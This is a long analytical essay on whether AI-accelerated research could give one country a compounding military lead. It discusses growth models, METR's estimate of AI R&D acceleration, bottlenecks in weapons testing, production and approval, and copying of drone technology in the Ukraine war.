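The clock-time lead stays the same because 1 divided by output falls by 0.1 each year for both countries. It starts at 1 for the leader and 1.25 for the follower, so the follower reaches each level of output 2.5 years after the leader. The leader's output would become infinite in year 10, so the formula must stop holding before then.

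The follower is always 2.5 years behind the leader, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, so his correction is compatible with Davidson's widening gap. Kokotajlo's hoarding projects keep the same ratio of 100 to 80 ideas while the difference between them grows. In Davidson's model the ratio grows too, because the growth rate rises with size. A follower 2.5 years behind has four fifths of the leader's output at the start, but less than a third in year 9.

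If a war depends on the ratio between the two sides' capabilities, the leader's position improves every year even though its head start, measured in time, gets no longer. The capability gap compounds, so the follower can be in much more danger than before while being no further behind in time.

### Trade and copying

The first objection Davidson considers to his own argument is that countries trade, so an economy's growth depends on the size of the bloc it trades with. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others on its own.

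Davidson thinks AI might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The current American share of 25 percent can't rise eightfold, so he presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

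But no country makes everything it needs. Making computer chips takes many essential steps, which are spread across different countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to rebuild the ones it lacked. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the smaller total, and it might accept the loss if economies were doubling every year. Russia and Ukraine are far from being able to accept such a loss, since both depend on Chinese materials or components for their drones.

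Davidson also asks whether partners would help exclude the rest of the world if they might be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such a split.

He finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover things, while the others can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it much easier for others to build similar models, partly because it included a graph showing how performance improved with more computation. A rival can also buy a robot or a phone and take it apart.

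Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their inventions abroad, and much of the manufacturing would also happen abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would make that effort.

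When development speed is constant, a fixed copying lag limits the gap between leader and follower. In Davidson's model, growth speeds up, so the gap keeps widening even if the lag is fixed. If the follower can always match what the leader had one year earlier, the leader is 1.2 times as large as the follower in year 5, twice as large in year 9 and 11 times as large by year 9.9. But if the lag shrinks as fast as growth speeds up, from a year at the start to about five weeks in year 9, the leader stays 10 percent larger throughout.

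Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether the lag would shrink in this way. Kokotajlo replied that human engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, by which time it would be obsolete. He also thought AI-run research would leak less. Once AI systems did the sensitive work, no human employee would know the secrets, and a foreign government could not place a human spy among the AI systems.

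Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling products and publishing results probably matter more. He also saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since the copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence, while Davidson had assumed that the followers would have powerful AI too. Davidson then accepted that an AI six months behind might be too weak to catch up during a very fast takeoff.

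In an arms race between countries with similar AI, Davidson's assumption seems closer to the truth. Kokotajlo's becomes more plausible the further ahead the leader already is, so secrecy is a poor explanation for how a small lead would start to grow. Neither was modelling a war, and Davidson deliberately left out military force, including the nuclear weapons that might protect a much poorer country.

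### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Both models assume that technology helps to produce more technology. This effect is easiest to look for in AI research. The best public evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.

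METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

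The published part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

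A single good invention can speed up progress for a while, even if AI does not help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain what it saw at Anthropic, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times its old level.

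Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

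Other evidence from the same month is consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI has measured its own researchers' use of AI. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, shows that this help is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79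 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks involved in running finished models.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of researchers' activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large that gap might be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

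AI models improve through better algorithms and more computation for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

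Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computation matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore work 4 to 9 times as fast to improve algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate of the required speedup to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

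If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, the feedback is weak, but it may still compound. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI assistance has to keep improving just to hold progress at the new rate. If it improves faster than that, progress accelerates again. Cotra considers this a reasonable default expectation, and a simple extrapolation of it leads to superintelligence within a year. This acceleration depends on other inputs not becoming limits. In a discussion of a similar model by Thomas Kwa, one reader describes researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If AI cannot speed up that half and every project needs it, even instant coding can only double their output.

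METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, and weaker evidence that the process is self-reinforcing. It provides little evidence about whether the leader is increasing its lead, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past while OpenAI was accelerating too. If two companies both double their pace and the leader discovers nothing extra, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, as in Kokotajlo's correction.

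Rivals' engineers can also use the models that the leading companies sell. But those companies have begun to hoard, as Kokotajlo predicted. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only if Anthropic's internal models are included, because the public ones could show a single jump with no change in the underlying pace. A rival government that watched only released products might learn late how far behind it was.

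### Why faster AI research is not yet faster weapons development

AI research is unusually well suited to this kind of feedback because researchers can write a change, run it on computers they already have and measure the result, sometimes within hours. A drone maker has to find parts, test the aircraft outdoors and produce enough of them to matter, and then someone has to train the pilots. Even Ukraine's ready-made thermal cameras took time to reach its drone crews.

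Lorica doubts how far METR's findings apply to complex real-world work, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Weapons development includes some tasks like that, such as finding an error in control software, but it also includes working out why crews in one sector keep losing drones when half of the reports are wrong. A model that scores twice as well on benchmarks will not necessarily find the cause twice as fast.

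One reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that software turns ideas into abilities with unusually few resources, but that a lead in software has to become something other than software before it can threaten a rival strategically. Davidson's figures suggest this could be slow. He considers an AI company with a temporary monopoly that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines. To outgrow the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would have to double its stock of them every month for nine months. Davidson originally expected a doubling to take about a year once AI could match human abilities, but he later came to think much faster growth was more plausible if AI software improved a great deal first.

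A leader in AI might improve its weapons sooner by using designs that existing factories can build. An army could also put better AI directly into its drones with little new manufacturing, as Quantum Systems did. These gains would compound only if they also sped up the next design.

An enemy can also interfere with a leader's weapons, as Russian crews did when they jammed Excalibur shells, whereas a rival laboratory can't jam Anthropic's models. In a war, better AI would help the people who design jammers as well as those who design shells.

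## How much of the cycle can AI shorten?

AI helps armies most in the early stages of an adaptation cycle, when people notice a problem, look for its cause and write new software. There is much less evidence that AI shortens testing, production, training and fielding, which depend on ranges, factories, instructors and official approval. If these later stages take more than half of a cycle, even instant diagnosis and design cannot double its speed.

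### AI in the weapon and AI in the workshop

Many of the most striking figures about military AI measure how well a weapon works, not how quickly engineers can change it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That is a large advantage over an enemy without such software, but it would be just as large whether the software had taken a month or three years to develop.

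Targeting figures are also a poor guide to development speed. American commanders use Palantir's Maven Smart System to find and manage targets. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figure is right, the system could process targets nearly 15 times as fast as that, so aircraft, munitions or commanders' decisions probably limited the pace of strikes. Production can limit a weapons programme in the same way when the software is finished long before the factory's work is.

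### Noticing and diagnosing

Ukraine's unmanned systems at the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* If the average stream lasts 20 minutes, watching them all would take about 100 people working full time. In 2025 the ministry reported that its image-recognition system, Avengers, could identify about 70 percent of the enemy equipment in such video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds.

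The ministry's figures measure how well Ukraine finds Russian vehicles, not how quickly it notices that its own drones are failing. The same video might show those failures, for instance if the picture kept breaking up over one stretch of road. Steckler notes that recognition models handle known categories of equipment reasonably well. They will probably do worse with a device that nobody has photographed before, which is the kind engineers most need to know about.

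AI can find patterns only in data that someone has kept. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI project as saying in 2024 that the data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Steckler also quotes a Navy official as saying that the Navy captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. The enemy can also try to mislead the software. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by posing as trees and hiding in cardboard boxes.

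Once someone has noticed a failure, AI could help find the cause by comparing crews' reports with equipment logs. Language tools used at the front to sort out configuration problems are a modest example. Excalibur's failures would have been harder to diagnose. A program might have distinguished bad coordinates from jamming within days by comparing each shot with the coordinates soldiers had called in, but it could not have fixed Washington's failure to respond.

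Sometimes crews have already diagnosed the problem, but their superiors do not want to hear about it. Steckler, who served in Army aviation, describes the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Crews found that the Shadow could not keep up, and some units left it behind when they deployed. Officers had few ways to report this, and reporting success was better for their careers, so the Army kept the pairing until 2025. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing, and an AI system that learned from them would have concluded that the Shadow worked.

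### Designing

Writing software is the part of design where AI has the best record. Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil, an internal platform for commercial language models, to write and debug code, among other tasks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Congress in May 2026 that 1.4 million people had used it in its first five months and had entered 65 million prompts, or about 46 each. Many of them probably did little more than try it.

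The clearest before-and-after time in Michael's testimony, *Science and Technology Posture* (2026), is for writing an operations order. The testimony reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce one for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. Such an order had historically taken six to nine months, so the work went four to six times faster. Much of that work is reading and drafting, which language models do well, whereas code for a weapon needs closer checking.

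Retraining a recognition model is design work that depends directly on the fighting. When Russian vehicles change their appearance, Ukrainian engineers can add new video to the training data and produce a model that recognises them. In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies train and test military AI models on data close to real conditions, with new data added daily.

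If better models help more drones survive and send back video, and that video then improves the models, Ukraine would have a small version of a compounding lead. The ministry's figures cover the number of video streams and tests, but they do not show how many days it takes to get a retrained model onto the drones after a new Russian vehicle appears. They also do not show how much each round of retraining improves the model, and more video of the same tank may add very little.

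Retraining can also make a model worse. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, where developers trained vehicles on crash data and the vehicles then made evasive manoeuvres so violent that they caused more crashes. Small drones also cannot carry much computing power. The best object-detection models that run on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, so a model that works well on a developer's computer may not work as well on the drone.

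American engineers often struggle to reuse each other's data. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, explains that one service may label and store its data differently from another. If the Army wants to adapt a Navy model, its engineers and testers may first have to reformat their retraining and test data. AI could probably help with the relabelling, but the rules on access to the data would remain.

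Fast development of a physical design can easily be wrongly credited to AI. The American firm SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler attributes none of this speed to AI. SpektreWorks was small and specialised, and had worked from Iran's Shahed drone. If a company uses AI to design a cheap drone in a year, the right comparison is SpektreWorks, not a fighter programme that took twenty years.

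### "Hours not years"

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects" to speed up the military's use of AI. The most ambitious for weapons development is Open Arsenal, which starts from technical intelligence (information about an enemy's equipment) and aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Each project had to give its intended users a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. The strategy also required monthly reports to senior officials, including measures of cycle time.

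Public accounts of Open Arsenal are vague. In May, Stanley (2026), who led the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the office had launched seven projects. He described Open Arsenal in broad terms, as a way to break down barriers between military and intelligence data. The same month, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) named GenAI.mil as the project the CDAO had already rolled out and described Open Arsenal in the future tense. In June, the CDAO backed a four-day Navy hackathon in San Diego where troops and technology companies were to build working software to support Open Arsenal and another project.

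None of these accounts names a weapon that Open Arsenal helped to field, or gives development times before and after the project. A project that works with intelligence may well keep its results secret, so their absence from public documents does not show that it has failed. Outsiders may find it even harder to judge in future. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, after President Trump ordered a rebranding of the Pentagon's AI organisation in November, experts wanted the organisation to publish more, as the CDAO used to do.

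Other American officials have set slower targets. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), a Navy official describes a new office that aims to field urgent solutions within three years, and an Army official describes a programme that turns soldiers' requests into fielded prototypes in months. A target of hours may be realistic for a change to a radio's software, but it is hard to see how that target could apply to a new missile.

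### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose an adaptation cycle takes 60 days, 25 of them for diagnosis and design. If AI makes those two stages ten times faster, they take 2.5 days and the whole cycle takes 37.5. If AI makes them instantaneous, the cycle still takes 35 days, so it is at most 1.7 times faster. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. When p is 25/60 and s is 10, the overall speed-up is 1.6.

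An army with slow procedures gains less from the same software. If its cycle takes 180 days, with the same 25 days for diagnosis and design, making those stages ten times faster cuts the cycle to 157.5 days, which is only 1.14 times faster. The quicker army's cycle goes from a third as long as the slower army's to less than a quarter as long. A difference in procurement rules can therefore matter more once both sides have good AI.

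AI might also save time by reducing how often the slow stages have to be repeated. A wrong diagnosis can send a useless change through testing, production and training before anyone finds out. If each attempt takes 60 days and half of all changes fail, a working fix takes 120 days on average. If better diagnosis raises the success rate to 80 percent, the average falls to 75 days. This is also a 1.6-fold gain, so engineers who use AI to check their first idea may do as well as those who use it to finish their work ten times sooner.

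### Testing

AI tools may produce more designs than anyone can test. Ukraine's defence ministry runs the Iron Range, where manufacturers test new equipment alongside military experts. According to UNITED24 Media, the range processed nearly 750 applications and carried out more than 550 tests in its first year, or about 11 tests a week. If AI let every manufacturer propose five times as many variants, the range would need five times the capacity or a good way to reject most of them before testing.

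Steckler reports that Ukraine changed its rules to cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from an average of one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. It could do this because the drones were cheap and the alternative was to fight without them. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." For a small drone, this reform saved far more time than AI could have saved in design.

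An army cannot treat an expensive aircraft in this way. The US Navy awarded a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. The aircraft first flew a year later, then spent six years in development and safety assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. Testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites.

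Simulation could reduce the number of live tests. *CyPhER Forge*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes a programme that combines a digital twin (a computer model that takes in data from the real aircraft as it flies) with an automated agent that plans and runs the tests. The agent would look for the flights from which engineers are likely to learn the most. According to G2Xchange's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER Forge)*, the programme aims to cut the number of required test points by a factor of ten. DARPA issued the call for proposals in early 2026, so this is still a target.

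Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in the January strategy, is also at an early stage. DARPA implements it through its DISCORD programme, which would use live sensor data and detailed simulation to generate new tactics as conditions change. DARPA's *DISCORD* gives 9 July 2026 as the deadline for proposals, which is also the strategy's target date for a first demonstration. The programme will last 24 months, according to FedOps, so it cannot finish before mid-2028. Other parts of the project may be further along, since Stanley told Congress in May that Ender's Foundry was drawing on data from live exercises.

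New tactics could shorten a cycle more than new weapons could, because nobody has to manufacture them. If a simulation showed that drones survived better on a different route, crews could try the route the next day. Whether the route worked would depend on how well the simulation's programmers understood the enemy's defences. Steckler blames limited early testing for the poor performance in Ukraine of the Switchblade, an American attack drone that was unready for Russian electronic warfare. The Switchblade would also have passed a simulated test if the simulated jamming had been as mild as the jamming in the real tests.

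Someone has to check simulations against real flights and real jammers. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. The cuts may speed up approvals, but they leave fewer people to find out whether a simulation is wrong.

### Producing

AI can help a factory order parts and plan shifts, but it cannot supply a motor that nobody has in stock. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a company that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that some components have only two or three suppliers in the world. Shipbuilders also compete for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who use the same engines in their generators. In this case, the growth of AI may be slowing the production of autonomous weapons.

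American drone makers also have a problem with parts, because China supplies many of the batteries, rare earths and simpler chips that drones need, and the United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America was "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. A language model might suggest a substitute for a Chinese battery, but a company would still need a factory to make it.

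Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Steckler attributes part of the shortfall to the weak industrial base, and also blames slow contracts and poor choices of aircraft. The Army has since begun converting depots that once made tank parts and artillery shells into drone factories. Judson (2025), in *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*, identifies scaling up as the hard part.

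The gap between use and production is widest for missiles. *Special Forces Advance Tech and Ops*, from a newsletter on defence acquisition, reports that American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the war with Iran. Manufacturers build 600 a year, so replacing the missiles fired would take almost three years. Using AI to halve the time it takes to design a better Patriot would not shorten this backlog.

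In 2026, the Pentagon gave contractors 21 days to send ideas for faster production and delivery. The Pentagon has not disclosed the contractors' plans, according to Oliverio (2026), *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the companies expect to save or whether the plans involve AI. Michael's testimony on AI in logistics is mostly about the future. He expects AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and wants advanced manufacturing to make spare parts close to the troops.

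Faster design can reduce a factory's output. Suppose a production line loses three days whenever it changes to a new model. If the model changes every 60 days, the factory loses 5 percent of its working time. If AI helps engineers design a new model every 15 days, the factory loses 20 percent. The army may then be better off introducing several improvements together, but waiting to do so would use up part of the time that AI saved.

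### Training

A Ukrainian FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, according to soldiers Steckler cites. The US Army's new course for small attack drones takes three weeks, and the Marine Corps' courses take two to 15 days. Either the Americans have found a much faster way to teach, or their graduates will need much more practice before they are useful in a war like Ukraine's.

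AI in the weapon could shorten this stage, because a pilot has less to learn if the drone can keep to its course after losing contact. So far, though, more autonomy has not removed the need for pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was still recruiting. An analyst in Steckler's study attributes at least 80 percent of a drone mission's success to the pilot's skill.

AI can also serve as an opponent or a tutor. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes American wargames in which troops would face an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. A language model would help them review what they had done. A pilot could play such a game many times in a week, whereas live exercises need aircraft, fuel and a free training area. The services would still have to measure whether good players become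 better pilots.

Some changes need much more training than others. An experienced crew may need an hour to learn a new radio setting. Ukrainian pilots started learning to fly the F-16 soon after the United States agreed to send the fighters in May 2023. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently.

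### Approval and trust

Getting permission to use software may take longer than writing it. An official has to authorise a program before it can run on an American military network, and Courtney finds that this routinely takes three to six months or more in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Under the January strategy, the newest AI models should be in use within 30 days of their public release. At the present pace, a model's developer might replace it before troops receive it.

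Courtney also finds that the services give little weight to each other's approvals. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start over. The Army assesses the same software separately for office networks and for devices in the field. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive rules the law does not require. Courtney considers this only a partial solution because the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused delays.

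AI might take over some of the checking. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army plans to work with OpenAI to speed up the accreditation of software from commercial vendors. Much of this work consists of comparing documents with rules, so AI could plausibly save a lot of time. But a person will still have to answer for the decision, and may not want to approve software in an hour when approval used to take three months.

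The people who receive new equipment also have to be willing to use it. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. Nobody had trained the crew or written guidance that might have resolved those doubts.

Faster testing can make this problem worse. The January strategy tells the department to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That may be sound for a cheap drone that flies once, but if a rushed system fails in front of the soldiers who depend on it, the army may lose more time regaining their trust than it saved on testing. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle as a warning because it was rushed to American troops in Vietnam and often failed.

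### What a major war would change

Some of these delays exist because the United States is not fighting for its survival. Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration with the rest of the force, and human oversight. In a total war with an equal opponent, he expects political resistance to disappear first and bureaucracy to speed up at the same time. Culture would change more slowly. Even in Ukraine, leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked low-tech.

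Money and urgency would speed up industry less. A country at war cannot build a battery industry in a few weeks, and Ukraine has spent years trying to replace Chinese parts without fully succeeding. Integration also takes time, even in an emergency. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making new AI software work with drones from many workshops, and hundreds of systems interfere with one another's radio signals at the front.

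Earlier wars partly support his caution. The US Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine after the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began. Troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and multi-year delays in supplying them led to hundreds of deaths. The United States greatly expanded its industry in the Second World War, but it had two years to prepare while others fought.

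Steckler chose to study autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. Programs that sort video or draft code need no airframe or battery, so they should spread more easily. Many of his examples also come from a peacetime institution. The US Army, for instance, began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. That shows how slowly the Army can change, but it is weak evidence of how fast a Ukrainian drone battalion can install an update.

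### Electricity and software-defined equipment

In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. They argue that technologies with a wide range of uses change armies profoundly but slowly, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. The electrification of factories shows why this can take so long. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building.

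On this view, a language model in an unchanged procurement office is like the single large motor. The January strategy similarly calls for "re-imagining" how the department would work if AI had existed from the start. Steckler draws on Ding's related argument that a country gains a military advantage by spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it first is not enough.

AI spreads faster than electricity did. GenAI.mil did not require rewiring every building, and more than a million people tried it within months. Future AI systems may also help to redesign the organisations that use them, which electric motors could not do. But an average of 46 prompts per user does not amount to a redesigned army, and the slowest parts of the adaptation cycle are still physical or legal.

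The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that simulation and software-defined equipment shorten the slow stages too. Engineers can change how a software-controlled radio or sensor behaves without building a new one. The US Army is moving in this direction by making its command systems work with counter-drone radars and cameras from different makers. Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* reports that the first systems have gone to the Middle East, and that the Army wants many of these updates to reach troops within 30 days.

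The invented 60-day cycle shows how much this could matter. The table divides it into seven stages and adds one change at a time.

| Stage | Days at the start | Diagnosis and design ten times faster | Simulation also halves testing | The fix is also software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnose | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Test | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
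| Produce | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Train | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Field | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

The last cycle is 3.4 times as fast as the first, about double the limit of 1.7 that applied when AI affected only diagnosis and design. Part of this gain does not come from AI, because a fix that needs no production or training would have taken 45 days anyway. AI and simulation then cut the 45 days to 17.5, making the cycle 2.6 times as fast.

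The enemy may also choose a weapon that no software update can stop. Russia did so with its fibre-optic and jet-powered drones, and Ukraine had to build and buy new equipment in both cases. If one side becomes very quick at changing software, its enemy has a good reason to attack with weapons that can only be countered by manufacturing new equipment.

Slow approval can cancel most of the gain even when a software change is enough. If the army needs another 90 days to authorise each update, which is the low end of Courtney's range, the software-only cycle takes 135 days without AI and 107.5 with it. AI and simulation make that cycle only about 1.3 times faster. Removing the 90-day wait without using AI would make it three times faster.

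## How quickly can the side that is behind catch up?

The side that is behind can copy a small drone's hardware in weeks and a new AI method in months, but it may fail for years to copy an advanced fighter aircraft. It starts with one advantage, because the leader has already shown which idea works. It is usually slowest to copy what it cannot see, such as software, training data and operators' skill.

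### What a captured drone gives away

Both armies in Ukraine have plenty of each other's equipment to study. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Russian state news agency TASS, describes a Russian workshop in occupied Donetsk region that sorts through about 1,500 captured Ukrainian drones every two weeks and assembles 300 to 400 working ones from their parts. The workshop mainly recycles drones rather than copying them, but workers who handle about a hundred a day will soon notice when Ukraine changes a component. On the Ukrainian side, a report in Dawn describes soldiers in Kyiv examining a captured Russian interceptor drone.

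Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) gives the shortest copying time for hardware. It reports that both armies encrypt their software against reverse engineering, but that each can replicate the other's hardware "in a matter of weeks". The article is unsigned and gives no dated example. It also reports that Russian changes lag Ukrainian innovations by three to six months, but that Russia had cut the time it needs to counter an innovation to two or three days. Jamming a new drone may well be much quicker than building its equal, but the article does not explain the difference between the two timescales.

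The side that is behind can plausibly still copy a small drone made from commercial parts in weeks, since much of the work is ordering the same motors and cameras. Even a country under sanctions can get some of the better parts. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone has used smuggled computing modules from the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

Software is harder to copy from a captured drone than hardware. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had reverse-engineered the hardware of a Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine was using against supply roads far behind the front, but lacked the software that made it effective. Russian specialists had earlier examined captured Bumblebees, another AI-guided drone. According to Ruzic, they praised the "highest quality"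 components in their reports and predicted that the technology would prove itself.

The Hornet report came soon after the capture, so it does not show how long the software will stay secret. In the jamming contest of 2024, Russian engineers recovered Ukrainian control software and began learning to use it. Thakur (2026), a retired Indian Air Force pilot, argues that autonomous drones may give away more than piloted aircraft do, because they store their tactics on a chip rather than in a pilot's head, and an enemy who captures the chip may find out how the drone evades defences. Encryption probably delays this, but nobody outside the two armies knows by how much. The recovered software would also be out of date if Ukraine had retrained its models in the meantime.

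### Copying an idea or an organisation

An enemy can copy some improvements without recovering a wrecked weapon. Russian forces systematically watch social media for tactical information, according to Defense.info, and combat video can show an enemy what a new weapon does. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem* describes the first confirmed Russian use of a drone "mothership", which carries smaller FPV drones deep behind Ukrainian lines. Ukraine had pioneered the idea. Watching one drone release another is enough to understand the main point, although the headline calls this reverse engineering.

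Russia has also copied the way Ukraine organises its drone forces. In November 2025 it created separate unmanned systems troops, "essentially following Ukraine's blueprint", according to an analyst quoted in razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*. The article concludes that a country with enough resources can copy such a model in months. But Ukraine had set up its drone branch in 2024, well over a year before Russia did. Russia had been quicker with one part of the model, the Rubicon centre.

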